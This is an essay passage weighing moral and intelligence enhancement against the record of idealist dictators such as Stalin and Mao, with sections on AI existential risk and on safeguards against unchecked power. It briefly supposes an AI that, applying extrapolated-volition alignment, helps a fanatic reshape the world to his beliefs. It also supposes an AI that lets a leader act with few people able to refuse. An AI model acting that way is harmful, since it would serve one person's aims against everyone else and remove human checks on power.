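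John Harris replied in 2011 that much wrongdoing comes from mistakes. *Moral Enhancement via Direct Emotion Modulation* (Douglas, 2011) quotes the central passage, where Harris argues that an aversion to a racial group, unlike an aversion to spiders, probably rests on false beliefs that other people can often disprove. He therefore sees reasoning and education as the obvious remedy, perhaps with help from cognitive enhancement. He objects to drugs that would change emotions directly without correcting any belief, because he thinks they would work badly, reduce people's freedom, and might even make people worse.

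Douglas answers that some hostility does not depend on false beliefs. Psychologists have found automatic fear or disgust towards other races in people who do not hold the usual stereotypes. Even where a false belief did cause the hostility, a treatment could reduce the hostility without correcting the belief. Painkillers relieve pain without curing its cause, and gradual exposure can reduce a fear of spiders without teaching the patient anything about them. Psychologists have since disputed how well measures of automatic bias predict behaviour, but that does not affect the point about treatment.

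Douglas gives the example of a judge from a racist background who knows his upbringing still biases his sentencing and could take a drug to reduce the bias. The judge already wants to be fair, but Stalin did not regard his hostility to kulaks as a bias, so he would have had no reason to take the drug.

In *Moral Bioenhancement, Freedom and Reason*, Persson and Savulescu (2016) respond to a later book in which Harris says that he only has to know what is right and that he ought to do it. They point out that people often fail to do what they know they ought to do. Some people with psychopathic traits, for example, understand that they should help others but feel no sympathy for them. Acting well therefore takes both sound judgement and a strong enough motive. Persson and Savulescu also concede that sympathy alone often goes wrong, because people feel it for suffering they can see and neglect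 suffering far away.

The officials in Xinyang who held back letters about the famine knew that people were starving, which supports this reply to Harris. But stronger altruism would not have been a reliable cure. Many communists had joined the party out of concern for the poor, so a drug that increased this concern might have made them more devoted to the party. Harris's fear that changing emotions could make people worse applies here, and Douglas admits that it might become a more serious objection than the other two.

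### The case for smarter humans

Some people think advanced AI will kill everyone unless somebody makes it safe, and that present-day humans may not be clever enough to do that. Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, who works on human intelligence amplification (HIA), argued for it in *HIA and X-risk part 1* (November 2025), where "X-risk" means existential risk. He has in mind gains of 30 or 50 IQ points, enough to make an average person a genius.

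He begins with what philosophers call the reversal test. Few people think that making humanity less intelligent would reduce the danger from AI. It would be a strange coincidence if the present level of intelligence were the safest, so raising it would probably help.

He also argues that doing good on a large scale takes more understanding than doing harm. Anyone with a knife can cut a patient, but a surgeon has to know where to cut and what to do next. Extra intelligence should therefore help people who are trying to do good more than people who are content to cause destruction. Persson and Savulescu also think harm is easier than benefit, but they conclude that adding to people's powers is dangerous.

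Benson-Tilsen's argument applies better to unsolved technical problems, such as making a highly capable AI safe, than to the famines. Stalin did not need a new idea to stop exporting grain or to let peasants leave Ukraine in 1933.

Benson-Tilsen responds to the objection that people need wisdom more than cleverness by arguing that wisdom and judgement are themselves difficult mental work, and that even values depend partly on understanding. He adds that if intelligence amplification is widely available, the decent majority will gain more power to restrain the few who would misuse it.

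He accepts that very intelligent people deceive themselves, but thinks self-deception gets harder as a danger becomes more concrete. People rarely jump off roofs in the belief that they can fly. Someone who understands how viruses spread will recoil from a contaminated needle, even though the virus is invisible. In the same way, smarter AI researchers might see sooner that they were building something that would kill them.

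In both of his examples, the person who makes the mistake suffers for it. Mao and Stalin, by contrast, were in no danger of starving in the famines in Xinyang and Ukraine. An AI that killed everyone would kill its builders too, so self-deception might be harder for them than it was for the dictators. But that would not protect people from an AI project that spared its builders and harmed only others.

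### Benson-Tilsen's list of dangers

In *HIA and X-risk part 2*, Benson-Tilsen lists every reason he can think of that amplification might increase the danger from AI. He says he does not believe many of them as stated, though some give him pause.

One concern is that enhancement would probably target IQ, because researchers can measure it, and so might produce people who are more capable but no wiser. He compares them to a three-year-old with an adult's strength, who would be a disaster unless he also had an adult's self-control.

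Another risk is overconfidence. People who are cleverer than everyone they meet may stop listening to advice and trust their own judgment too much, especially about when they may break the rules. The first people to use a controversial technology might also already be unusually reckless.

Benson-Tilsen also worries about the first large group of enhanced people. If they form a close community, they may make the same mistakes at the same time and be slow to notice one another's faults, while the public trusts them too much. The Chinese leadership had a similar weakness. At Lushan, the other leaders did not disagree with Peng until Mao attacked him, and then they joined the attack.

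### Strategic judgement and careless philosophy

In the discussion of *HIA and X-risk part 2*, Wei Dai, a cryptographer who also writes about philosophy and AI, raised a different objection. He supposed his IQ was 145, which would mean about 11 million people were smarter than he was. Almost all of them, including the mathematician Terence Tao, were not trying to reduce the risk of an AI catastrophe. Ten years earlier, he could have assumed they had not heard of the problem, but many now had. He concluded that strategic competence, the ability to see which problems matter most and how to approach them, seems to have surprisingly little to do with intelligence. If so, smarter people might create new strategic problems faster than anyone could solve them.

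Other commenters pointed out that 11 million was too high, and Dai revised his estimates to roughly 6 or 7 million. This makes little difference to his argument. A greater weakness is that many of those people may have considered the danger and judged it small, or may prefer other work. Dai's evidence counts against their strategic competence only if he is right about the danger.

Benson-Tilsen replied that strategic competence, like solving deep philosophical problems or understanding people very unlike oneself, requires both high intelligence and other traits that nobody has identified. More intelligence helps people who have those traits a lot, but it is an inefficient substitute for the traits in people who lack them. He still thinks amplifying intelligence would be very valuable, but he also wants to find out how to encourage the other traits.

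Dai supports raising human intelligence too, although he thinks humans are "really terrible at strategy". He has written that most people lack both the mental capacity and the philosophical tradition to reflect well on their values. Greater intelligence could give them the capacity but not the tradition.

Dai discussed the tradition with Richard Ngo, an AI researcher who doubts that more philosophy would make the world safer. Ngo pointed out that elites have often been the most fervent believers in communism, while ordinary people took it less seriously. Dai answered that Ngo was confusing careful reasoning with intellectual life in general, most of which is careless. When Ngo asked for historical examples, Dai named China's 1911 revolution, which ended the monarchy. In his view, Sun Yat-sen tried to make China a democracy overnight without the education or culture to support it, and the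 failures of government that followed eventually led to communist rule.

Thirty-eight years of warlords, civil war and Japanese invasion separate the two revolutions, so careless philosophy can be only a small part of the explanation. The monarchy might also have collapsed without Sun. But the example shows why Dai and Ngo can both be partly right, since a very clever intellectual may still be careless enough to adopt a theory of government before anyone has worked out what it requires.

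Ngo puts more emphasis on temperament. He thinks people with an overwhelming desire to change the world often act from fear or another emotional disturbance, and that they would do less harm if they were healthier and cared less about status. Dai doubts that people can care much less about status, and worries about the effects if they did, because wanting others' respect also makes people behave well.

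### Would fanatics change their minds if they thought longer?

The most hopeful argument for enhancing idealists is that better reflection might improve their values as well as their factual beliefs. Althaus and his co-authors consider this in their 2026 essay on fanaticism because some researchers want AI to follow the wishes people would have if they knew more and were more like the people they wished to be. They argue that applying this approach to a fanatic could have terrible results. Many fanatics want above all to see their beliefs vindicated, and reject the idea that knowing more should change them. They may also wish to be more devout and unyielding than they already are.

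A ruler who has had thousands of people tortured and executed for his faith would have to accept, to learn the truth, that his life's work was a series of pointless atrocities. An AI trying to spare him that pain might instead help him reshape the world to fit his beliefs. Hitler, Stalin and Mao were remarkably good at winning power, and fanatical regimes often reason practically about weapons while staying dogmatic about everything else. Greater intelligence might improve only their practical reasoning.

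Althaus and his co-authors do not think every fanatic is beyond reform, and some did change, including Kopelev and Zeng Xisheng, the party leader in Anhui. But by the time Zeng came to regret the Great Leap Forward, millions of people in his province had died, so a slow change of heart is a weak safeguard when the person holds power.

### If false beliefs were the main cause

Benson-Tilsen assumes that anyone could use the technology, because limiting it to people of good character seems to him impractical and unfair. Society would then have no say in who becomes more intelligent, but it could still choose whom to trust with power. What it should look for in those people depends on which of the three accounts of the famines and executions one accepts.

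On the belief account, enhanced idealists would be safer than ordinary ones on technical questions such as crops. The psychological studies give less reason to expect improvement where a fact threatens someone's loyalties. It would make sense to test how accurate candidates' judgement is instead of relying on IQ, for example by having them write down dated predictions with a probability for each. About nine in ten of the things a well-calibrated person calls 90 per cent likely will happen. Mao's target of 525 million tonnes for the 1959 harvest would have failed such a test within a year. The test cannot assess beliefs with no date attached, such as the belief that communism is inevitable.

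The main safeguard would be better information. Statisticians whose careers did not depend on the results could measure the harvest, and planners could try new methods in a few districts first. In Guangshan County, an independent count would have shown that the quota was more than 85 per cent of the actual harvest.

### If values and certainty were the main cause

On the value account, greater intelligence could make a leader more dangerous even if all his beliefs were true. Suppose he values his goal at 100 million lives and gives full weight to the 10 million people his policy will kill. With a 5 per cent chance of success, he puts the expected benefit at 5 million lives, so he rejects the policy. If enhancement raises the chance to 20 per cent by making him more competent, the expected benefit rises to 20 million lives, and he goes ahead.

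Intelligence might also help him find a gentler policy, but he will choose it only if he cares enough about the victims of the deadly one. Suppose the gentler policy kills nobody and has a 15 per cent chance of success. The deadly policy raises that chance by only 5 percentage points, which he values at 5 million lives. That is less than the 10 million lives it takes, so he prefers the gentler policy. But if he counts each victim as a tenth of a life, the 10 million deaths count as only 1 million, and he chooses the deadly policy.

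We would therefore want people who accept firm limits on what they may do to others, and who can say in advance what result would make them give up their plan. An interview is a poor way to find them, because a clever candidate can work out the right answers. It is better to look at how candidates have behaved when acting decently meant giving something up, especially towards people who could do nothing for them.

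Even good screening leaves some risk. Imagine 1,000 candidates, of whom 10 are dangerous. A test catches 9 of the 10 and wrongly rejects 50 harmless people, leaving one dangerous person among the 941 who pass. If we choose 50 of them at random, there is about a 5 per cent chance of including the dangerous one. If dangerous candidates are clever enough that the test catches only half of them, the chance of including at least one rises to about 24 per cent.

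Firm limits on everyone reduce the need to identify the dangerous few. Persson and Savulescu imagine an extreme version, the God Machine, a computer that reads people's minds and stops them just before they murder, torture or rape. An elected assembly could review its rules but could not remove the ban on killing innocent people. Harris finds the machine horrifying, and Persson and Savulescu do not expect anyone to build it. Such a ban is also hard to write. Stalin claimed that the people on his lists were guilty, so a ban on killing the innocent would not have protected them unless someone else decided who was innocent. Limits on plainly visible acts, such as a rule that no official may stop hungry people from leaving a district, are harder to evade.

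### If unchecked power was the main cause

A more intelligent dictator might be better at noticing when his officials lied, but he might also be better at silencing critics, and his officials might be better at lying. On the institutional account, neither his intelligence nor his character reliably protects people. The most useful trait to look for in a leader is a willingness to hear criticism and give up power, and the best evidence of it is how they have treated subordinates who contradicted them. But the main safeguard is other people's power to overrule and remove the leader.

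Sharing power among enhanced people would help less if they all made the same mistakes. Suppose each of three reviewers has a 20 per cent chance of missing a fatal flaw in a plan. If their mistakes are independent, the chance that all three miss it is 0.8 per cent. If they learned the same theory from the same teachers and always make the same mistakes, the chance is still 20 per cent. Some reviewers should therefore come from outside the group, even if they are less intelligent.

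One reader of the essay on fanaticism argued that any great inequality of power is dangerous, because nobody can guarantee that a kind ruler will stay kind. Someone defending the essay replied that rivals of similar strength are more likely to fight destructive wars, and that the values of whoever holds power matter most. This reply has some force when the rivals are armed states, but much less when they are courts, elections and newspapers inside one country, which can restrain a leader without an army.

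### Safeguards worth having on every account

Some safeguards would help whichever account is right:

| Safeguard | If the leader is mistaken | If he cares too little | If nobody can overrule him |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protection for people who report harm | He learns the truth | Others learn what he is doing | Officials have less reason to hide bad news |
| Freedom to leave and to receive outside aid | People he wrongly thinks are well fed can survive | People he would let die can survive | Relief does not depend on his permission |
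| Small trials with a stopping point set in advance | The error shows up early | Fewer people are at risk before others can object | Critics have an agreed reason to stop |
| Removal by people he did not appoint | Someone better informed can take over | Someone more humane can take over | He can no longer block correction |

Stalin and Mao could have ignored the first three. Written rules protect nobody if the leader can cancel them, so it matters most that people outside his control can remove him. Firm limits on killing, which the table does not include, also help on every account because they stop a mistaken leader as well as a ruthless one.

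Safeguards such as trials and outside reviews take time, and an idealist who thinks a rival is about to build a dangerous AI will want to skip them. Benson-Tilsen describes advanced AI as a problem that people get only one chance to solve, because the first serious failure could kill everyone. If so, a small trial might not be possible, and replacing the leader afterwards would be too late. The people checking a project would need the power to stop it before it began, based on an argument rather than proof of harm.

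### How far the comparison holds

Stalin, Mao and Pol Pot are a poor sample of idealists. They rose through revolution, civil war and struggles inside their parties, where people unwilling to use violence were likely to lose or leave. Societies that choose leaders by other means may get people with much better values. A study of famines and purges also leaves out the many idealists who changed their countries without mass killing. Althaus and his co-authors cite Martin Luther King, who had strong moral convictions but rejected violence and stayed open to evidence.

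Neither the dictators nor the participants in the psychological experiments had enhanced intelligence. People with an extra 50 IQ points might reason about their own values, or deceive themselves, in ways that nobody has observed.

In at least one respect, enhanced idealists could be more dangerous than Stalin and Mao. Both leaders needed thousands of officials to carry out their orders, and some delayed, refused or protested in letters. Soviet judges who were reluctant to apply the decree of August 1932 saved some of the people it condemned. Someone with powerful AI might need far fewer people to cooperate, so fewer could refuse.
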